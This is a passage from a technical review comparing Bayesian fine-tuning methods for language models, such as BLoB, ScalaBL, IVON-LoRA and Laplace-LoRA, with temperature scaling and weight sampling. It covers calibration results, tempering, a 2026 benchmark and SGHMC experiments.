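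The largest model in their experiments was Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights. Laplace-LoRA did not fit on the 80-gigabyte graphics processor that they used. The benefit of the variational methods was smaller here:

| Method, on Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 93.1% | 5.1% | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 93.3% | 4.1% | 0.26 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 92.6% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
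| ScalaBL, 10 draws | 92.4% | 4.4% | 0.27 |

The larger model was already much better calibrated after standard fine-tuning. An ensemble did about as well as either variational method and was slightly more accurate. Most of the remaining improvement came from Winogrande-small. On the other five datasets, standard fine-tuning averaged 0.24 and ScalaBL averaged 0.19.

ScalaBL adds 2,064 parameters to the 32-billion-weight model, and BLoB adds 5.3 million. Samplawski and colleagues argue from this difference that only ScalaBL can scale to frontier models, but even BLoB's addition is less than 0.02% of the model. Both methods also run the model ten times per prediction, which adds far more computation. The 32 billion figure is also misleading as a measure of scale, since only 1,032 numbers in the model had a distribution under ScalaBL.

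### IVON-LoRA: changing the optimizer

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, took a simpler approach by fine-tuning the adapter with IVON, the variational optimizer from the GPT-2 experiments, instead of AdamW. This gives both $A$ and $B$ a distribution. IVON gets the variances from the curvature average it already keeps, so they need no extra storage. The added computation took less than 1% of each training step.

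For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, a standard adapter has 65,536 parameters. The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Random numbers | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 32,768 (all of $A$) | 32,768 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 32,768 (all of $A$) | one, shared by all layers |
| ScalaBL | 8 | 16 |
| IVON-LoRA | 65,536 (all of $A$ and $B$) | none beyond what AdamW stores |

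The 2024 experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the six question sets, with three runs each. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, repeated the comparison on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, with five runs each. These are the averages:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AdamW | 76.1% | 21.8% | 2.24 |
| | IVON, mean weights | 78.9% | 17.2% | 1.60 |
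| | IVON, 10 draws | 77.8% | 10.6% | 1.11 |
| | Weight averaging (SWA) | 77.2% | 13.1% | 0.73 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 75.7% | 7.3% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| | IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| | IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |
| | BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |

According to the abstracts, IVON improves accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and ECE by 4.6 on Llama-2-7B, and by 1.3 and 5.4 points on Llama-3.2-3B. These gains all come from using the mean weights, without averaging over draws, so they show that IVON finds a better point estimate. Averaging over ten draws improves ECE further, by 6.6 points on Llama-2-7B and 3.2 on Llama-3.2-3B.

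IVON has the best accuracy in both comparisons, but its probabilities are worse than those of the other Bayesian methods. On Llama-2-7B, even SWA had a better NLL than IVON with ten draws. SWA averages the weights from several points late in training and predicts with that single average, so it is not Bayesian and needs no extra compute for prediction.

The accuracy gain of 2.8 points is probably partly due to a weak baseline. The 2024 experiments ran AdamW with default settings for 10,000 steps, or about 62 passes over Winogrande-small. Standard adapters in the BLoB experiments averaged 77.7% on the same model and question sets after half as many steps, though they also adapted the output layer. IVON beats that average by 1.2 points. When Cong and colleagues searched for AdamW's best learning rate in 2025, IVON led by 1.3 points. A gain of slightly more than one point therefore seems realistic.

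For the 2025 results, Cong and colleagues also pruned each adapter matrix after training by setting the most uncertain 10% of its entries to zero. This considerably improved calibration. Pruning random entries worked less well, so IVON's variances contain information about which weights matter.

They also tried tasks in which the model writes an answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampled 32 solutions to each test problem and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% when the solutions came from four draws of the weights. The improvement reached 3.7% with 512 solutions from 64 draws. This is one of the few results in which drawing several sets of weights, rather than using only their mean, improves generated text, and it takes no more computation than sampling the same number of solutions from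 one model.

### Tempering

IVON-LoRA's distribution is much narrower than the one Bayes' rule prescribes for its prior and data. Narrowing a posterior in this way is an example of tempering. The general form is

$$p_\kappa(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\kappa}\, p(w)$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $\kappa = 1$, while setting $\kappa = 2$ counts every training example twice. Statisticians call $1/\kappa$ the temperature, so a posterior with $\kappa$ above one is "cold". Temperature scaling is a different operation. In the variational objective, tempering means setting $\lambda$, the weight on the average loss, to $\kappa$ times the number of training examples.

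In the mushroom example, a poisonous red mushroom without spots raised the probability of setting A from 0.5 to 0.88. The same evidence would have raised it to 0.98 with $\kappa = 2$ and to 0.99995 with $\kappa = 5$.

In 2024, Cong and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by making it as small as they could while training stayed stable. In 2025, they used these values:

| Dataset | Training questions | $\lambda$ | Times each question counts |
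|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 500,000 | 781 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 500,000 | 446 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 500,000 | 222 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,560 | 1,000,000 | 391 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 1,000,000 | 202 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 1,000,000 | 106 |

IVON's variance is $1/(\lambda(h+\delta))$, so for the same curvature $h$ and weight decay $\delta$, these settings make each standard deviation 10 to 28 times smaller than $\lambda = N$ would.

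A rough calculation shows why $\lambda = N$ would be difficult. Guessing on Winogrande-small gives a loss of 0.69 nats per question, or 444 nats for all 640. If a typical draw from the prior does as well as guessing, moving away from the prior can reduce the total loss by at most 444 nats, so the best distribution cannot have a larger KL divergence than that. Halving the spread of one weight adds 0.32 nats to the divergence, so this could happen for only about 1,400 of the roughly 2.3 million weights in the Llama-3.2-3B adapter. The rest would have to stay close to the prior's full spread, adding noise to every prediction. With $\lambda = 500{,}000$, the spread could be halved for about a million weights. A much narrower prior would also reduce the noise, so tempering partly makes up for a poor prior.

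One can also temper the distribution after training by scaling the noise in the draws and leaving the means alone. Cong and colleagues tried this on five college subjects from MMLU after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA. Cutting the variances to a fifth raised accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and hardly changed calibration. Using no noise raised NLL only from 1.27 to 1.29. Sampling from the distribution was therefore barely better than using the mean alone on these unfamiliar questions, where uncertainty about the weights should matter most.

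The temperature of the other methods is harder to determine. BLoB updates the KL term with a separate optimizer and learning rate, and the last batch of each pass carries half of the term's total weight. For Training-Free Bayesianization, Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every weight on the KL term corresponds to some tolerance in the search, but only a weight of $1/N$ gives standard variational inference. They set the tolerance to 0.3% for every dataset because it worked well, not to match that weight. Their proof also assumes a prior centred on the trained weights, which already depend on the data.

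### Belief or tuned noise?

A posterior should follow from a prior and the data. If researchers choose the temperature for stable training or good test scores, a critic can object that the spread is a noise level, tuned like a learning rate or dropout rate. The probabilities may still be useful, but they no longer express the beliefs that 640 questions justify. The results with a single searched $\sigma$ support this objection, because a real posterior should reflect which weights the data constrain, yet replacing BLoB's spreads with uniform noise did not worsen performance.

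Defenders of tempering can answer that the likelihood is wrong, and that Bayes' rule is only right when the likelihood is. For instance, benchmark labels are often cleaner than ordinary data. If five people independently gave the same answer to a question, their agreement has probability $p^5$ under the model, so the question should count five times. This is a good reason for $\kappa = 5$, but justifying $\kappa = 781$ the same way would take 781 people per question. Correcting the likelihood can also mean giving questions less weight, because near-duplicates should each count for less than one.

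Another defence comes from image classification, where researchers had found that cold posteriors often predict better than the Bayesian one. This cold posterior effect looked like evidence against Bayesian neural networks in general, but Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of it in their near-exact posteriors. They traced it largely to data augmentation, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each picture. With augmentation, the training loss is no longer the likelihood of $N$ independent examples, so $\kappa = 1$ loses its usual justification. Much of the image result is therefore not evidence against Bayes' rule. The same explanation doesn't apply to IVON-LoRA, whose training put each question in one fixed template and used no augmented copies.

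These replies can justify modest tempering, but not tempering by factors in the hundreds. Extreme tempering also did not produce the best probabilities. Laplace-LoRA, which counts each training question once, had a lower average NLL than IVON-LoRA on both models, although its linearized predictions may explain some of the difference.

Making fewer numbers random reduces the need for tempering. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) give each of an adapter's $r$ components a random switch and learn the probability that it is on. They use the standard objective, with no extra factor on the data. At rank 8, a model with 64 adapted matrices has 512 switches. If each starts with even odds, fixing all of them takes 355 nats, less than the 444 available from Winogrande-small. They report excellent calibration with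 no loss of accuracy. But the switches capture uncertainty only about how much of the adapter to use, and the millions of weights in $A$ and $B$ are still point estimates.

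## The 2026 benchmark of Bayesian adapters

Most of the evidence for Bayesian adapters comes from the people who developed them, and each group chose its own baselines, models and training length. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark that the research institute SRI International released in June 2026, runs the main methods through the same code on the same data. Four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL, so they have a stake in the outcome. Their main conclusion goes against that interest, because they recommend temperature scaling for someone who mainly wants calibrated probabilities.

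### Nine methods under the same conditions

Samplawski and colleagues compared standard fine-tuning, fine-tuning with weight decay, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) and ScalaBL. They left out IVON-LoRA, which had the best accuracy in its developers' comparisons.

The text models come from the open Qwen3 family and have 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The vision models, which answer questions about pictures, have 2, 4 or 8 billion. Every method trains rank-8 adapters for 5,000 steps, with four examples per step. Methods that sample use ten draws per prediction, and the scores are averages over four random seeds.

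Each method was run with the settings from its original code, some of which probably suited the new models badly. With the 0.6-billion-weight model, BLoB answered 50.1% of the two-option questions in Winogrande-small correctly, no better than guessing, while standard fine-tuning got 57.4%. BLoB still had the lowest ECE of the nine methods on this test, 0.016, because its confidence was also close to 50%.

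### Datasets with little left to learn

Since 2023, nearly every paper on Bayesian adapters has used the question sets from the original Laplace-LoRA experiments. Samplawski and colleagues argue that most of these sets have little "headroom", meaning fine-tuning barely improves on the pretrained model. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model raised accuracy only from 0.912 to 0.918. A fuller table in the same paper gives 0.912 for the fine-tuned model too, which would mean no gain. On OpenBookQA, all nine methods scored between 0.919 and 0.925. When the pretrained model already answers most of the questions correctly, a Bayesian adapter can improve little except the model's confidence, and temperature scaling does that with much less computation.

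The benchmark therefore adds harder tasks. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a circuit drawn in text characters outputs true or false. SLAKE has yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and MathVerse has mathematics problems with diagrams. In SymbolicRegressionQA (SRQA), the model picks the equation of a plotted curve from four options. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight models, with NLL in the last four columns.

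| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy before and after standard fine-tuning | Standard | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.912, 0.918 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 0.511, 0.760 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 0.502, 0.513 | 4.76 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 0.789, 0.892 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
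| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 0.387, 0.842 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| SRQA | 10,000 | 0.673, 0.966 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Fine-tuning has less room to improve results on Circuit Logic than it appears, because the pretrained model's score of 0.387 is worse than guessing. In another of the paper's experiments, several methods scored exactly 0.613 on circuits with every seed. About 61% of the circuits therefore seem to have the same answer, which those models always gave, while the pretrained model probably always gave the other one. Fine-tuning scores 23 points higher than the 0.613 a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

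Even on Circuit Logic and SRQA, where fine-tuning improved the models a lot, standard fine-tuning had a lower NLL than either BLoB or ScalaBL.

### One tuned number against a learned distribution

BLoB has a small advantage over temperature scaling on the older question sets. The benchmark gives results for five model sizes on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which makes fifteen comparisons. BLoB had the lower NLL in ten and temperature scaling in four, with one tie. BLoB's average lead shrank from 0.10 nats at 0.6 billion weights to between 0.01 and 0.03 at the next three sizes, and at 14 billion temperature scaling was ahead by 0.02. TFB, which adds noise to a finished adapter at a single level found by search, did worse than temperature scaling in all fifteen comparisons.

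Samplawski and colleagues also found that larger models were better calibrated after standard, non-Bayesian fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, ECE fell steadily from 0.363 at 0.6 billion weights to 0.057 at 14 billion, while the share of wrong answers fell at nearly the same rate, from 0.399 to 0.065. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, and at every size the measured ECE was about nine tenths of the error rate. The larger models were therefore almost as certain as the small ones, but right more often. Where they still made many mistakes, they remained badly overconfident. On Winogrande-small, the 14-billion-weight model got 21% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.20.

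This weakens the case for Bayesian adapters on tasks where large models already make few errors, but a larger model's confidence may still be unreliable on hard questions.

### More training data, smaller gains

Winogrande has training sets of several sizes that share one test set, so it can show how the benefit changes with the amount of training data. The table gives the NLLs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The second row is the number of times each model saw every training question, calculated from the fixed 5,000 steps.

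| Training questions | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 125 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| Standard | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

When trained on 160 questions, BLoB has an NLL 2.3 nats lower than standard fine-tuning, but with 10,234 questions the two are practically equal. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce, which fits the theory, because more data narrow the posterior. But the number of passes over the data fell from 125 to 2 as the training set grew, so the models trained on more questions had less opportunity to memorize them. Stopping the runs on small training sets earlier would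 probably have removed some of the Bayesian advantage, as it did in BLoB's own experiments.

The Bayesian methods have no advantage over temperature scaling with 160 or 640 questions, and they do best against it with 2,558. On the smallest set, BLoB and ScalaBL even have an NLL above 0.69, the value from giving each option a 50% probability.

This comparison is unfair to the Bayesian methods, though. The temperature was tuned on 30,164 held-out questions, 189 times as many as the 160 in the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labelled questions would train on more than 160 of them. The other datasets had much smaller held-out sets. On ARC-Challenge, tuning the temperature on 299 questions gave a result within 0.02 nats of BLoB's. Even those 299 could have been added to BLoB's training set, making it 27% larger.

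### Ten runs per answer, and Laplace's memory

A typical training run in the benchmark took 5 to 20 minutes with any of the methods. At prediction time, however, every sampling method was much slower than a single adapter, with or without temperature scaling, because each prediction required ten runs. The draws took no additional memory because the benchmark processed them one after another.

Laplace-LoRA doesn't run the network ten times, but its peak memory during prediction was far higher than that of any other method and rose steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues reported only 1–5% more memory, for instance 8.43 gigabytes instead of 8.34 on Winogrande-small, but they measured fine-tuning plus the curvature calculation, whereas the benchmark measured prediction.

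The difference matters because Laplace-LoRA needs gradients for every new question. Computing them requires working backward through the network, so each layer's intermediate results must stay in memory. Fine-tuning keeps these results anyway, so measuring the curvature then adds little memory use. Ordinary prediction can discard them as it goes, so it needs much less memory than Laplace-LoRA. Both measurements can be right, but the benchmark's figure matters more in practice because a deployed model spends its time predicting.

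Laplace-LoRA's results were also uneven. It had the best NLL of all nine methods on the largest Winogrande set. On ARC-Easy with the 14-billion-parameter model, it was right 97% of the time but had an ECE of 0.41, so its average confidence was about 56%. Yang and colleagues had seen a milder form of this underconfidence with Mistral-7B.

### Choosing which examples to label

The clearest gain for Bayesian adapters came from active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SRQA with the 8-billion-weight vision model. They started with ten random labelled examples and repeated three steps:

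1. Train a new adapter on the labelled examples for 1,000 steps.
2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled examples and score how useful a label for each would be.
3. Label the ten with the highest scores and add them to the training set.

For standard fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the score was the entropy of the prediction, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. The Bayesian methods, among which the benchmark counts ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, used a score called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement):

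$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each draw's prediction}]$$

The mushrooms show why the subtraction helps. For the red mushroom without spots, setting A gives a 0.88 probability of poison and setting B gives 0.12. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. Each setting's own prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.37, so the BALD score is about 0.33. A second mushroom has a pinkish cap and faint spots, with both features set to 0.5. Both settings predict 0.5 for it, so its BALD score is zero. The average prediction has the same entropy for both mushrooms, but only a label for the red one would help decide between A and B.

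All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had better NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, ensembles and TFB were also strong, and BLoB did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA failed because it had too few examples to estimate the curvature well.

It isn't clear that better choices of examples caused the gain. The paper describes no control in which each method trains on randomly chosen examples. If the batch size was the usual four, the first adapter trained on its ten examples about 400 times, and standard fine-tuning does badly under those conditions however the data is chosen. The researchers suggest that ScalaBL did well because its small number of random values limits overfitting, which would also help with randomly chosen examples. ScalaBL is also their own method, so this result needs independent replication more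 than the others do. Training a standard adapter on the examples ScalaBL selected would show how much the selection contributed.

### What remains of the catch-up

The benchmark supports the claim that Bayesian fine-tuning has caught up in accuracy. On Winogrande-small with the 8-billion-weight model, BLoB scored 0.771 and standard fine-tuning 0.760. But these methods were developed mainly to improve calibration, and temperature scaling, which tunes a single number, provides most of that improvement with a tenth of the computation at prediction time. BLoB's lead over temperature scaling also disappeared at the largest model size, and developers generally use bigger models when they can. These results probably don't depend much on adapter size or model family, since Samplawski and colleagues found the same broad trends at ranks from 4 to 32 and with Google's Gemma 3.

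Defenders of Bayesian adapters reply that temperature scaling needs held-out labelled data, while Laplace-LoRA, as Yang and colleagues stress, can use every label for training. This helps when labels are scarce, but the advantage is modest because a few hundred held-out examples were enough on most of the benchmark's datasets. Their more important reply is that temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it cannot identify unfamiliar ones.

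### Testing the reply on noisy scans

In the benchmark's noisy-image experiment, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight vision model on SLAKE's medical scans, then added random noise to the test images. The noise's standard deviation went as high as 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. They also measured the average entropy of the wrong answers. With standard fine-tuning, the model's wrong answers were still confident, while those with BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive with these four methods.

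This result counts against the defenders, but the experiment is a weak test of their claim. A method that lowers its confidence on every image will also be less confident in its mistakes on noisy ones. Noise can also shrink the network's logits. If the gap between the yes and no logits falls from 4 on a clean scan to 2 on a noisy one, a temperature of 2 gives confidences of 0.88 and 0.73. Temperature scaling then appears to respond to the noise, but the lower confidence on the noisy scan comes from the original network.

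Other changes in the test data gave mixed results. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the 8-billion-weight model answered questions from five MMLU subjects. Temperature scaling had the lowest average NLL, at 0.77, followed by ScalaBL at 0.80, Laplace-LoRA at 0.81 and BLoB at 0.89. At 14 billion weights, temperature scaling led all three by wider margins.

Circuit Logic fits the defenders' argument better. The same problem can appear as a diagram or a formula, so a model can be trained on one form and tested on the other. Averaged over four model sizes, BLoB's NLL was lower than temperature scaling's, at 0.45 against 0.47 on formulas and 0.64 against 0.69 on diagrams. With the 4-billion-weight model, temperature scaling did worse on diagrams than no correction. Tuning the temperature on formulas had raised the model's confidence on diagrams from roughly 88% to 91%, although it was right only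 61% of the time. A correction learned on familiar data can therefore shift confidence the wrong way on unfamiliar data. But BLoB's advantage was inconsistent. With the 1.7-billion-weight model, it did worse than temperature scaling on both formulas and diagrams.

A fairer test would mix clean and noisy scans and measure how often a method is less certain about the noisy one, but the benchmark does not report this. On yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling never changes which of two images the model is more certain about, so it would score the same as standard fine-tuning. If a Bayesian adapter scored higher, the improvement would be one that temperature scaling cannot provide.

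## Sampling the weights instead of fitting a Gaussian

Some Bayesian researchers think that IVON, BLoB and Laplace-LoRA are the wrong methods to scale up. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, Sommer and Rügamer argue that a Gaussian is too rigid to describe a neural network's posterior, and they propose sampling the weights instead. In the mushroom example, Laplace could centre its Gaussian on only one setting, whereas a sampler can collect some weights near A and others near B. Sommer and Rügamer also say that sampling now takes about as long as optimization, when it used to take 10 or 100 times as long.

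### How a sampler works

Izmailov and colleagues used the full dataset for every gradient in their near-exact runs. Stochastic-gradient samplers use small batches, like ordinary training. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, give the steps for a common one, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC). With one scaling constant set to 1, they are:

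1. Start from trained weights $\theta$, with the momentum $m$ at zero.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss on a batch, including the prior's penalty.
3. Move the weights, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon m$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size.
4. Update the momentum and add noise:
$$m \leftarrow (1-\epsilon\alpha)\,m - \epsilon\hat g + \sqrt{2\epsilon\alpha/N}\;\zeta$$
Here $\alpha$ is a friction constant, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\zeta$ is fresh standard normal noise.
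5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Discard the early weights, then save a snapshot at regular intervals, for instance every 1,000 steps.
6. To predict, run the network once with each snapshot and average the probabilities.

Without the noise, this method is gradient descent with momentum, which settles at a local minimum of the loss. The noise keeps the weights moving, and its size is set so that the time they spend in each region is roughly proportional to that region's posterior probability.

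The arithmetic is simplest without momentum, when each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon\hat g + \sqrt{2\epsilon/N}\,\zeta$. In the IVON example, the weight had a curvature of 0.01, and with 10,000 training examples its posterior had a standard deviation of 0.1. If $\epsilon = 1$, each step's gradient moves the weight 1% of the way to the minimum of the loss, and the noise adds a variance of 0.0002. The weight's standard deviation $\sigma$ stops changing when $\sigma^2 = 0.99^2\sigma^2 + 0.0002$, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.100.

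Batches disturb this balance because their gradients are noisy too. If the typical gradient error is 0.01, $\sigma$ rises to 0.123. Making the step ten times smaller lowers it to 0.102, but the weight then moves through the posterior ten times more slowly. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains that a sampler with a fixed step size settles on a biased version of the posterior. Classical samplers correct such errors by accepting or rejecting each step, but that test is hard to do with batches. Sommer and Rügamer consider the bias a smaller problem than poor starting points and too few snapshots.

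A single run of the sampler, called a chain, rarely crosses from one valley of the loss to another, so researchers start several chains from separately trained networks. Without the noise, this method becomes a deep ensemble.

### The evidence from image networks

Sommer and Rügamer support their position with four cases. Two come from *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which Rügamer also co-wrote. The wide convolutional network comes from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024).

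| Network | Sampled weights | Test | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of 8: accuracy 90.0%, NLL 0.30 | Accuracy 91.4%, NLL 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette (photographs) | Ensemble of 4: accuracy 76.9%, NLL 0.99 | Accuracy 77.3%, NLL 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Weight averaging: NLL 0.56, calibration error 0.014 | NLL 0.31, calibration error 0.005 |
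| Llama 3 8B | 218 million | Detecting unfamiliar text | SGD: AUROC 0.80, English loss 4.20 | AUROC 0.95, English loss 4.40 |

The sampler used for the ResNet and the vision transformer relies on the randomness of the batches instead of adding its own noise. The weights move at constant speed, and the gradient changes only their direction. Sommer and colleagues prove that relying on batch noise distorts the posterior if that noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so they rescale each weight by an estimate of its gradient noise. They also cancel any step whose numerical error is unusually large. When they left out this check, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

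The gains over ensembles of the same size are modest, and the networks were not especially accurate. Eight sampled ResNet-18s together reached 91.4%, while Shen and colleagues reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with one much smaller ResNet-20 trained using IVON.

A direct comparison with the Gaussian methods is also less favourable than Sommer and Rügamer suggest. They write that sampling beat both variational inference and Laplace on ResNet-18. With one chain or one fit each, the results were:

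| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.4% | 0.44 |
| Laplace | 89.2% | 0.45 |
| IVON | 87.4% | 1.62 |
| Sampling | 88.6% | 0.35 |

Sampling had the best NLL, but Laplace was slightly more accurate. IVON's NLL was so poor that its settings were probably wrong for this network. Sommer and colleagues ran IVON with default settings, but for the samplers they tried step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. Shen and colleagues had reported an NLL of 0.219 for IVON on the same dataset.

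Better evidence against fitting a Gaussian comes from a film-review classifier with 2.7 million weights. Duffield and colleagues found that Gaussian methods did much better with a tempered posterior, while samplers needed hardly any tempering. This suggests that some of the need for tempering comes from assuming a Gaussian shape.

Paulin and colleagues' sampler goes through the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the batch error. But it doesn't target the full posterior. It samples from

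$$p^*(\theta) \propto p(\theta \mid D)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the trained network and $\rho$ is a width that the researchers choose, about 0.14 in one experiment. The extra factor keeps the chain close to $\theta^*$, in a region where sampling is manageable. A weight that hardly affects the loss therefore gets a spread that depends partly on $\rho$, much as the starting curvature influenced IVON's spreads on GPT-2. The method can follow the shape of a valley better than a Gaussian can, but each chain is still tied to one trained solution.

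### The Llama 3 experiment

The Llama case is the only one of the four that uses a large language model. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned the last transformer layer of Llama 3 8B on science textbooks and froze the rest, so 218 million of the 8 billion weights had a distribution. They ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel for 20 passes over the text and kept only the final weights from each chain.

The models predicted the missing last word of 100 short scientific statements, first in English and then translated into Samoan, a language the textbooks did not contain. A good measure of uncertainty should be higher for the Samoan versions. AUROC is the probability that a random Samoan statement gets a higher uncertainty score than a random English one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

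| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, disagreement | Loss on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| SGD, one model | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| SGHMC, one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| SGHMC, ten chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and disagreement is the BALD score from the active-learning test. A point estimate gives only one model, so there is no disagreement to measure.

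However, the English loss rose from 4.20 to 4.40, so the ten chains together gave the right word about 18% less probability than the SGD model did. Some of this increase may be chance, since the SGD loss varied by 0.14 between random seeds.

A more serious problem is that the baseline was one SGD model. Models from ten ordinary fine-tuning runs would also differ in their predictions, and Duffield and colleagues did not test such an ensemble on Llama. They note that the injected noise becomes very small when the dataset is large, so an ordinary ensemble already approximates the posterior to some extent. Reducing the noise made the results worse on the film-review classifier, so the noise may have helped on Llama too. But without a comparison against an ordinary ensemble, we can't attribute the rise from 0.80 to 0.95 to sampling.

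The single chain's AUROC of 0.17 means that its snapshots usually disagreed less about Samoan than about English. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed in one valley of the loss and collected nearly identical weights, which made similar predictions even on unfamiliar text. Anyone who took that agreement as a sign of safety would usually have trusted the model more on Samoan than on English.

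Samoan is also an easy case, because ordinary language-identification software could separate it from English. The MMLU tests of Laplace-LoRA required a harder distinction, between familiar and unfamiliar subjects in the same language.

### Does sampling take as long as optimization?

Sommer and Rügamer's claim of parity applies only "once a good starting value has been determined", which usually means after normal training, so sampling adds to the total computation. Sommer and colleagues recommend about half as much sampling as training, for a total of 1.5 times ordinary training. Paulin and colleagues trained each network for 20 epochs and sampled for another 40, for a total of 3 times. IVON added about 20% to the training time of GPT-2, and Laplace-LoRA typically adds a few percent to fine-tuning.

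These figures are for one chain. Eight chains from separately trained networks take 12 to 24 times as much computation as training one network. That is reasonable for someone who would otherwise train an ensemble of eight networks, but few developers of large language models would train such an ensemble.

On a regression task with about 1,500 examples, Sommer and Rügamer found that one sampling chain did as well as an ensemble of 35 ordinary networks and took less time. The network had only about 700 weights, so this is good evidence only for small networks.

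For language models trained from scratch, the evidence is thin. Sommer and colleagues sampled all the weights of a 10.8-million-weight model that predicts Shakespeare, rewritten in modern English, one character at a time. IVON's largest GPT-2 had about 70 times as many weights. At SGHMC's best step size, the perplexities were:

| | One network or chain | Four networks or chains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.07 | 4.45 |
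| SGHMC | 4.72 | 4.26 |

Sampling helped in both columns, but four ordinary networks did better than one sampled chain. Researchers have run samplers on larger language models for other purposes. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes interpretability work on models with up to 100 million weights that uses samples to measure the shape of the loss around the trained network. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses sampling to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, but samples only the attention weights in its language experiments.

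Tuning adds to the computation required. On the Shakespeare model, a step size ten times too large raised the perplexity of a single SGHMC chain to 22. The newer sampler performed much better there, but on the vision transformer, raising its step size from 0.15 to 0.20 worsened NLL from 0.77 to 1.06, which was worse than the ordinary ensemble. Sommer and Rügamer agree that such samplers are highly sensitive to their settings and call for large studies of how to choose those settings. *HyperMC*, from September 2026, proposes an automatic tuning method, so the problem was still open then.

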